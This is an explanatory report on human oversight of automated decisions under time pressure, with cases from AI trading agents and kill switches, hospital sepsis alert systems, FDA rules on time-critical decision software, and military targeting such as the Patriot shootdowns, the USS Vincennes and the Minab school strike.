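Unlike Knight's and Citigroup's systems, which followed fixed instructions, an AI agent can devise its own trading strategy. Central banks have become more worried about this in the past year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England committee that watches for risks to the financial system, saw no systemic risk yet from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that AI trading agents could collude and amplify price swings (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

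In a June speech, *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden (2026), called a human in the loop for every agent action "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested exploring circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In September, the Bank's governor called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

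Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that only 2% of the UK financial firms that fully answered an October survey had AI agents with broad autonomy. Of the same firms, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Breeden also noted that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

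The main fear is that many agents will do the same thing at once. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November that traders might rely on a few AI models trained on similar data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). If those models all sell, the market can collapse even while every firm stays within its own limits. The Bank of England is running simulations to find out which features of agents make this herding more likely.

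A kill switch for AI traders would be harder to build than an ordinary circuit breaker, which only has to measure a price. The switch would need to identify which orders came from AI and whether the AI was at fault. According to Business Quarter, firms will need to establish which system started a transaction and on whose behalf. Turning off many AI traders together could also remove buyers when the market most needs them, as the firms' separate pauses did in 2010. Briefly stopping all trading would avoid having to single out the AI, but would inconvenience everyone else.

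### When automatic limits work

Automatic limits suit trading unusually well because a firm can measure much of its possible loss in dollars, and a machine can compare that figure with a limit before every order. The harm AI agents do often can't be measured this way. An operator can cap how much an agent spends or how many files it deletes. A cap of 100 deletions would have stopped the agent that was clearing the wrong folder, even if the technician never saw the alert. But an agent can e-mail a trade secret to a competitor in a single message, and a cap on the number of messages would not prevent that.

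Mistakes in trading are also easier to repair than mistakes such as leaking a trade secret to a competitor, which can't be undone. Exchanges can cancel some trades, and a firm can usually sell shares it bought by accident, although this can be very expensive, as it was for Knight.

An exchange can also stop everyone who trades on it, and regulators can make several exchanges stop together. There is no equivalent mechanism for AI agents. A company that sells access to a model can cut off its own customers, but it cannot halt a rival's agents or copies of a model that people have downloaded.

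Finally, a halt has to do less harm than continuing. Most investors lose little if they cannot trade for 15 minutes. Barr also warned that agents could move deposits out of a bank faster than the bank can respond. A freeze on withdrawals would slow such a run, but it would also stop people from paying their rent, and the prospect of a freeze might make them withdraw sooner.

Operators of AI systems can borrow several measures from electronic trading. They can set hard limits on anything they can count, both per action and in total, and decide in advance which problems require staff to disconnect an agent before trying to repair it. These measures help less when the harm comes from the content of a single output. For example, a hospital can limit how many drug doses an AI system recommends in an hour, but one wrong dose may kill a patient.

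## Clinical alerts and the limits of clinicians' attention

Hospitals use software to warn staff when a patient may be becoming dangerously ill. Unlike a faulty trading program, which can lose millions of dollars in a minute, most illnesses leave staff time to check a warning. But a nurse or doctor may get many warnings, most of them false, and have only seconds to spare for each.

Sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, is a much-studied example. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, cite an estimate of 11 million deaths a year worldwide. Antibiotics and fluids work better the sooner they start. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality.

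Suppose 10% of patients with sepsis would die even with prompt treatment, and each hour's delay multiplies that risk by 1.04. Taking ten minutes to check each alert would then cause about one extra death per 1,500 patients, while overlooking the alerts for six hours would cause about one per 40. Clinicians therefore usually have time to check an alert properly, although they have less time when a patient's blood pressure is already collapsing.

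### From score to treatment

A sepsis alert works in five steps:

1. A model calculates a risk score from the patient's record, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines. Epic's model, which hundreds of US hospitals use, does this every 15 minutes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the software sends an alert.
3. A nurse or doctor notices the alert.
4. They judge whether the patient really has sepsis, perhaps after an examination or a blood test.
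5. A doctor orders treatment and a nurse gives it.

Computers do the first two steps almost immediately. The others depend on people who are also looking after other patients.

Treatment therefore depends on prior approval, and an unanswered alert leaves a sick patient untreated.

### Why most sepsis alerts are false

Epic Systems, a US company that makes software for patient records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in about 7% of the stays. The model gave an alert for 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and gave no alert in 83% of the other stays (its specificity).

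In a group of 1,000 patients, those rates work out as follows:

- 70 patients have sepsis. The model flags 33% of them, which gives 23 true alerts and 47 missed cases.
- 930 patients do not have sepsis. The model wrongly flags 17% of them, which gives 158 false alerts.

Staff therefore get alerts about 181 patients, of whom only about one in eight has sepsis. The main reason is the low base rate of sepsis. Patients without it outnumber those with it by 13 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false alerts. If the model had caught all 70 cases with the same specificity, 69% of its alerts would still have been false.

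Staff also already know about some of the patients whom alerts correctly flag. Of the 6,971 stays with an alert in the Michigan test, only 183, or one in 38, involved patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each alert, finding one such patient would take more than six hours. A nurse who glances at the alert and moves on may be making a reasonable choice for each patient, although some patients will die as a result.

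Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently, using billing codes. The definition of onset determines whether an alert counts as early.

The first version also included antibiotic orders in its score, so a score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. A model that mostly detects a doctor's existing suspicion gives the doctor no extra time. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that the first version's accuracy on one measure fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

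### What an earlier warning costs

A hospital can get earlier warnings by lowering the alert threshold. Suppose a patient's score is 3 at noon and rises by one point an hour. A threshold of 9 produces an alert at 6 p.m., while a threshold of 6 produces one at 3 p.m. But more patients without sepsis will reach a score of 6 than a score of 9.

The Michigan results allow a rough estimate of how many more false alerts a lower threshold would produce. The first version ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold far enough to catch 60% of cases would produce 42 true alerts and about 386 false ones per 1,000 patients. The hospital would catch 19 more cases but get about 228 more false alerts, or 12 for each extra case.

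A hospital can also wait for stronger evidence before its system sends an alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a version of TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University, that waited for a sign of organ dysfunction after clinicians gave feedback on the system. With this approach, staff get somewhat less warning but have fewer false alerts to check.

### The revised Epic model

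Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

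The comparison of the systems used thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table converts the results to 1,000 patients at each system and counts only each patient's first alert. The last column shows how long the true alerts came before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | True alerts | False alerts | Median warning |
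|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 41 | 25 | 165 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 109 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 35 | 21 | 63 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 43 | 3.2 hours |

At the same sensitivity, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were true, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. But staff still got about three to seven false alerts for every true one.

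Differences in the base rate also make it hard to predict how an alert system will perform at another hospital. The model flagged 12% of patients without sepsis in Oregon and 4% at MetroHealth. Yet a larger share of Oregon's alerts were correct (26% compared with 20%), because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

Staff could see more alerts than the table suggests, because the model keeps recalculating each patient's score. The typical patient at Michigan had 93 scores, each of which could cross the threshold. Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold and found that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours before sepsis. The figure was 24 to 69 for alerts within four hours before sepsis, and 4 to 8 if an alert counted as correct when sepsis began at any later point in the stay. Software can therefore identify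 patients to monitor much more efficiently than patients who need treatment within hours.

Hospitals can reduce repeat alerts by silencing them for a while. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert and found that it greatly reduced the total, although most of the remaining alerts were still false. The silence can also delay a needed alert, and eight hours is longer than the median warning time at all four health systems. If a nurse correctly dismisses an alert at noon and the patient gets worse at 2 p.m., the next alert cannot come until 8 p.m.

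The model gives no useful warning for some patients. Its developer advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a count, so Wong and colleagues left them out. Faster lab results might help these patients, since improving alerts later in the stay cannot.

The study may also make the model look better than it is. The researchers could identify sepsis only in patients who eventually received antibiotics and a test for infection. An alert may have prompted staff to order both, making the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

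### Alert fatigue and override rates

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after receiving too many, especially false or irrelevant ones. It leads to the opposite mistake from automation bias, but a tired clinician may make both mistakes because both save the effort of checking. For example, they may ignore a correct alert about one patient and then accept wrong advice about another.

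Staff may ignore alerts for reasons other than tiredness. If seven in eight alerts are false, a sensible doctor will want more evidence before acting on one. Staff may also dismiss an alert because they are already treating the patient.

Override rates for clinical alerts are hard to interpret. Prescribing software, for example, warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies, and doctors override many of these warnings. Suppose 90 of 100 warnings are irrelevant to the patient. A doctor who judges every warning perfectly will override 90% of them, while a doctor who clicks through them all will override 100% and miss ten real dangers. To tell the two doctors apart, a hospital has to have someone check a sample of overridden warnings against the patients' records.

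Staff do respond to some alert systems. In two years of data from five hospitals, the sepsis alert system TREWS produced 31,591 alerts from 469,419 patient visits, or about one for every 15 visits. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. They had to open a separate page to do this, which takes more effort than closing a pop-up.

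Even so, clinicians evaluated only 53% of TREWS alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. At Emory, the typical true alert from Epic's system comes only 1.4 hours before clinicians suspect sepsis. If Emory's staff responded at the same speed as the TREWS clinicians, they would leave nearly half of Epic's alerts unevaluated after an hour.

COMPOSER, a system at the University of California San Diego, created even less work for each person. Boussina and colleagues report that it sent 235 alerts a month in two emergency departments, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed only 5.9% without responding, and in more than half of cases they said they would notify a doctor immediately. Responses stayed consistent over the five-month study. The study was too short, and its alerts too rare, to show how nurses would respond after several years or if other software also sent them alerts.

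COMPOSER's designers limited false alarms by having the software withhold some predictions. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* that it marks a case as "indeterminate" if the data look unlike its training data, for example because of errors or missing values. Boussina and colleagues cite a 75% reduction in false alarms from this method. However, staff get no help from the software with unusual patients, who may also be the hardest to diagnose.

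The San Diego team also chose to send the alerts to nurses rather than doctors. An emergency doctor there might have 15 to 20 patients at once and would see an alert only after opening that patient's chart. Nurses open charts more often, and they decided which alerts to pass on. This saved doctors time reviewing alerts but took up some of the nurses' time.

### Why prompt responders can look better than they are

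The best-known result for TREWS comes from a 2022 study by Roy Adams and colleagues. Patients with sepsis had 18.7% lower mortality if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if nobody evaluated it in that time, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. The researchers described this only as an association. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that answering alerts faster would prevent nearly a fifth of deaths.

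Freethink gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which may be slow to answer alerts and also slow to do everything else. A made-up hospital shows how much this could matter. It has 1,000 patients with sepsis, and answering the alerts makes no difference to whether they live:

| | Well-staffed wards | Overwhelmed wards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 600 | 400 |
| Mortality | 10% | 15% |
| Alerts answered promptly | 90% | 40% |

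The prompt group has 540 patients from the well-staffed wards and 160 from the overwhelmed ones, and 78 of the 700 die (11.1%). The late group has 60 and 240, and 42 of the 300 die (14%). Mortality is 20% lower in the prompt group, a slightly larger gap than the real study found, even though the alerts had no effect.

Patients' symptoms could also distort the comparison. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly when sepsis is obvious and hesitate when the signs are unusual, and patients with unusual signs may do worse because of how their illness presents. The bias can also go in the opposite direction if staff hurry to the sickest patients. Anyone who dies within three hours, before a clinician has looked at the alert, is counted as a death in the late group.

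Adams told Freethink that a broad team of experts tried to control for as many such factors as possible. This makes the result more convincing, but researchers can adjust only for what they can measure, and hospital records may not show how stretched a ward was at 3 a.m.

Boussina and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing all patients with sepsis before and after COMPOSER began sending alerts, regardless of how quickly staff responded. They studied 5,065 patients over 705 days before the change and 1,152 over 145 days after it. Mortality was 9.5% after the change, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without COMPOSER. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) would mean 22 lives saved in five months.

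Mortality before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so the observed fall accounts for only 0.8 percentage points of that benefit. The other 1.1 points come from the statistical model's estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. Such a rise is plausible because the later period ran from December to April, and hospitals may be busier in winter. The researchers allowed for seasonal effects, but they had no other emergency department to compare with over the same months. The fall in mortality was also statistically significant at only one of the two sites.

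Other measures improved. Staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments and tests for 53.4% of patients, compared with a predicted 48.4%. Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately. For one typical patient, the estimated wait was 7.7 hours, compared with 14.5 hours if the nurse had answered that no infection was suspected. The antibiotic comparison has the same weakness as the TREWS result, since nurses probably called a doctor about the patients who most obviously needed antibiotics.

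The study did not cover patients who had an alert but no sepsis. Some of them may have received antibiotics they did not need, which can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. A full estimate of the benefit would have to subtract these harms.

### What randomised trials add

A fairer test randomly assigns patients or wards to care with or without alerts, then compares everyone in the two groups, including patients whose alerts nobody answered. Such trials are rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of systems for emergency care, found that only three of its 11 studies had measured effects on care or patients in practice. One was a randomised trial, and the other two were studies of COMPOSER and TREWS.

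The randomised trial, at a single centre in Thailand, compared machine-learning alerts with standard care. With the alerts, 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, versus about 60% without them. By three hours, the gap had narrowed to about 5.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment. But if the 4% estimate holds and mortality is 10%, treating 8% of patients an hour sooner would save only about one life per 3,000 patients with sepsis, so a trial would need to be very large to detect the effect.

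Boussina and colleagues describe two small, earlier randomised studies. One tested another machine-learning system on 142 hospital patients and found lower mortality and shorter stays. The other tested Epic's sepsis score at a single centre and found that patients in the alert group had more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The second study has not led to consistent benefits elsewhere, but it suggests that even a mediocre model can help if staff have a good routine for responding to it.

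The evidence that alerts can lead to earlier treatment is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they save lives. The large 2026 test of Epic's new model measured only how well the model predicted sepsis. A hospital that switches to the new version can reasonably expect fewer false alerts, but it would have to run a trial to find out whether fewer patients die.

### How US regulators treat urgent decisions

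The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance is not legally binding.

To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four criteria. Roughly, it must:

1. not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace
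2. work with medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines
3. support a professional's decision with recommendations
4. let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

In its guidance, the FDA (2026) considers that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for an independent review. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. A more detailed explanation of the software's reasoning does not solve this problem, since a busy doctor would also need time to read it.

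Several of the FDA's examples differ only in how soon someone has to act:

| May avoid regulation as a device | The FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and test results | Predicts the risk of a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a care plan for chronic back pain | Suggests a care plan for acute back pain after an injury |
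| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Uses near real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or the hospital stay |

The FDA lists sepsis alerts among the products it regulates, even though sepsis usually allows hours to respond. A regulated product has not necessarily been shown to help patients. Mirugwe reports that about 96% of AI medical devices reached the US market through the 510(k) route without evidence from clinical trials. This route generally requires a company to show that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale.

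### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026, and its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The revision changed very little for urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the 2022 version had excluded time-critical software under the third criterion. Critics objected that the statute's third criterion contains no reference to time. The FDA moved the exclusion to the fourth criterion, where it fits better because lack of time makes independent review harder. A further version on 29 January removed a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

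The revision did relax the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, developers generally had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends one option, such as a particular antibiotic, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A single answer is quicker to read than a list, but it gives a hurried doctor less reason to consider alternatives.

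The FDA still has not defined "time-critical". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that software that makes predictions about the next 24 hours needs review before sale, but that it is unclear how much further ahead it must predict to avoid review. Developers of software that predicts problems over the next week have to guess whether it needs review or ask the FDA. Like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the rule accounts for people's need for time to check a machine but does not specify how much.

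Some lawyers also doubt the evidence behind the rule. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics article from 2004, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The FDA could cite newer evidence, such as the experiment in which people prescribing for imaginary aliens followed flawed advice more often when timed. However, the results for pathologists working under a countdown were less clear, and experience with urgent cases may protect doctors in ways a laboratory game cannot show.

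A bigger weakness is that the rule considers how urgent a decision is but not how many decisions the doctor must make. The FDA exempts software that lists treatments for kidney failure from device regulation if, among other things, its users can be expected to have enough time and training to understand the guidelines behind it. A doctor with a crowded clinic may still spend only ten seconds on the list. Sepsis is more urgent, but a nurse who gets fewer than two sepsis alerts a month can spend ten minutes on each. Hospitals could measure how much time staff actually have by tracking how soon after an alert someone opens the patient's chart and what they do next.

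## Approving military targets at speed

Armed forces use software both to shoot down incoming missiles and to choose buildings to bomb, but the two tasks allow very different amounts of time for checking. An incoming missile can travel 60 kilometres in a minute, so the opponent's attack determines how long the defenders have to decide. Planners who want to bomb a barracks can usually take another day to check that it is still used as one, because the building does not move.

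Commanders planning strikes do face some external pressure to act quickly. They want to hit missile launchers before the enemy moves them and leaders before they hide, and speed is generally an advantage in military rivalry. But a force that strikes a thousand sites on the first day of a war has largely chosen that pace, and it could leave the doubtful sites for later.

### From finding a target to striking it

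The details vary between armed forces, but most strikes go through roughly these steps:

| Step | What people have to establish | Where AI can save time |
|---|---|---|
| Find | That something might be a target | Software scans more images and video than analysts can watch |
| Identify | What it is, who is there and whether the law allows an attack | Software summarises documents and compares old images with new ones |
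| Plan | Which targets matter most, which weapon to use and what harm it may do to civilians | Software ranks targets and suggests weapons |
| Approve | Whether to go ahead | Software puts the case on one screen, but a commander still has to judge it |
| Strike | Whether anything has changed since approval | In missile defence, software can fire by itself |
| Assess | What the weapon hit | Software compares images from before and after |

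Palantir's Maven Smart System is the main US software for planning strikes. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the system lets staff plan a strike in a single program and cuts hours or days of work to minutes. It can suggest targets and help rank them, and it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents.

Finding a possible target faster does not make it easier to establish what the target is. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader's compound near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive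 press, a claim the US military rejected.

Early versions of Maven were also worse than people at recognising objects. According to Pentagon data from a 2024 report, cited by Air Force Times, Maven was right about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Current models are probably much better, but the Pentagon has published no comparable figures for them.

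### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and recommends when to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing all three people aboard.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) explains that the jet's flight path led the software to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew checked for an identification signal and found none, because the jet's equipment was not working. They had about a minute to decide and thought a missile was coming for them.

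The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may die, so it is hard to blame them for the mistake. The inquiry also found much earlier causes. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of those Iraq was likely to have. Training had concentrated on generic threats and had not taught crews to recognise false alarms. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which limited what the crew knew about other aircraft in the area.

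On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the case in *Army of None* (2018). The radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to shoot.

In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the poor sharing of information between units. It also found that the Army had trained operators to trust largely automatic software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. But in the war, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

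This is the same base-rate problem that makes most sepsis alerts false. Suppose all those flights had passed within range and the software had mistaken only one in 10,000 for a missile. It would have given about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. An operator with a minute to decide can do little about that ratio, but the people who choose the classification rules and decide when to switch on automatic fire have months to work on it and can do more.

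### What the crew of the USS Vincennes saw

Time pressure can cause a disaster even when a person makes the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner bound for Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, an advanced system for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles, but its captain decided to fire.

The US military's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), reconstructed the events from the ship's recorded data. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and the Vincennes fired about seven minutes later. By then the captain had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for only 3 minutes and 40 seconds, during which the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats and turning sharply.

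The crew came to believe that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. One operator reported a military identification signal, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Others called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The ship's data show that it was climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian signal. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings, which the crew took as further evidence of a threat.

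Fogarty found that Aegis had worked well and that the captain had acted reasonably on what the crew told him. He suggested that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Once the crew expected an attack, they seem to have fitted later information to that expectation. In drift-diffusion terms, they started close to the threshold for "hostile" and had little time to gather evidence against it.

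The error was avoidable despite the time limit. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate nearby, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, though his crew had fewer distractions because the Sides was not in the gun battle. The US later acknowledged that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats. Its captain could not get more time to respond to a suspected attack, but he had some choice about whether to be in a gun battle under a civilian air route.

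A person's approval therefore does not make a quick decision safe. A useful display would have shown the captain whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so nobody would have had to read out numbers under stress. Automatic firing might have done better that day, because the recorded data were right, but it did worse in 2003 with wrong data.

### The claim of 20 seconds per target in Gaza

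In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in the magazine +972. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him about software called Lavender, which marked people as suspected members of armed groups. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war and was wrong about 10% of the time. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

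The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that its systems were tools to help analysts, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Nobody outside the army has been able to measure how long the reviews took, so the 20-second figure remains an allegation from an insider with direct experience.

If the figures are right, the checks could hardly have caught the errors. An error rate of 10% would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and most of them would have passed a check that they were male. Checking all 37,000 names would take 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,170 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty officers who can each concentrate for six hours a day would need 51 days for the longer checks. An army could find twenty more officers or approve fewer strikes. The officers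 said many of the strikes hit men at home at night, so the army could probably have waited another day in many cases.

People's knowledge of AI may affect whether they defer to such software. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and some then got advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most.

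The result suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officers trust it more than they should. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The experiment also did not compare time limits, so it cannot show how having only 20 seconds to decide affects an officer's judgement.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). A UN mission later counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*).

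The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall separated them by 2016.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. That is about one every 86 seconds, more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

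#### What officials have said about the causes

The first explanations conflicted. One person familiar with the strike told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said the target list included an arms depot in the same area. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the list.

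In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the report. The headline goes too far, because the review reportedly found several causes:

- **Old intelligence.** US databases still listed the site as military, although a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.
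- **A missed warning.** An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.
- **Staff cuts.** The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.
- **Reliance on AI under time pressure.** Staff had much less time than in past wars to settle on targets, and some expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It did not.

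The reported details suggest that the analyst's warning never reached the people planning the strike, although some press accounts say that the military ignored warnings. The Decoder, relaying a report by the Los Angeles Times, also describes a missed note and systems that did not share information.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is consistent with the officials' account, because software can work as its makers intended while its users wrongly assume that it checks something.

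The evidence for these claims varies a great deal:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A precision strike hit the school | Satellite images and verified videos |
| The school had been separate from the base for years | Satellite images |
| The United States carried out the strike | Strong physical evidence and unnamed officials; Central Command's commander testified that it "correlated" with a US attack, but the US has not formally accepted responsibility |
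| The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff | Several news investigations and a letter from senators |
| The 2019 warning never reached the planners | Unnamed officials |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials in September; others had doubted in March that technology was to blame |

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that leaders had also delayed ordering a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike for months. That account also comes from unnamed sources.

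#### Whether more time would have prevented it

The school was a fixed building that had probably been on a target list for years. Albergotti's sources say that Central Command maintains such lists over decades, that military lawyers examine them, and that people normally review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. There was therefore a lot of time to check this site, at least until somebody ordered the attack.

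To recognize the school, a reviewer had to compare new satellite images with old ones or look the site up elsewhere, because looking longer at the same database would not have helped. Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses, and Albergotti notes that an internet search could have prevented the disaster. Under the earlier distinction between lack of time and lack of information, the reviewers lacked information, but they could have found it in minutes if they had the time and a reason to look.

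Central Command's one remaining civilian-harm specialist could not have done this check on the day. Six hours of concentrated work on 1,000 targets allows about 22 seconds for each, close to the time the Israeli officer described. A team of ten would have had 3.6 minutes for each. But nobody had to do the work in one day. At half an hour each, 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, so the ten-person team could have finished in less than two weeks.

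*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme, launched in 2022, that would have mapped where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. They may be right, but they have an interest in defending the programme.

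### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

One strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate overall. Shabibi's investigation for Airwars tried to find out by comparing alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven arrived there. The Intercept published the work too, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures:

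| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

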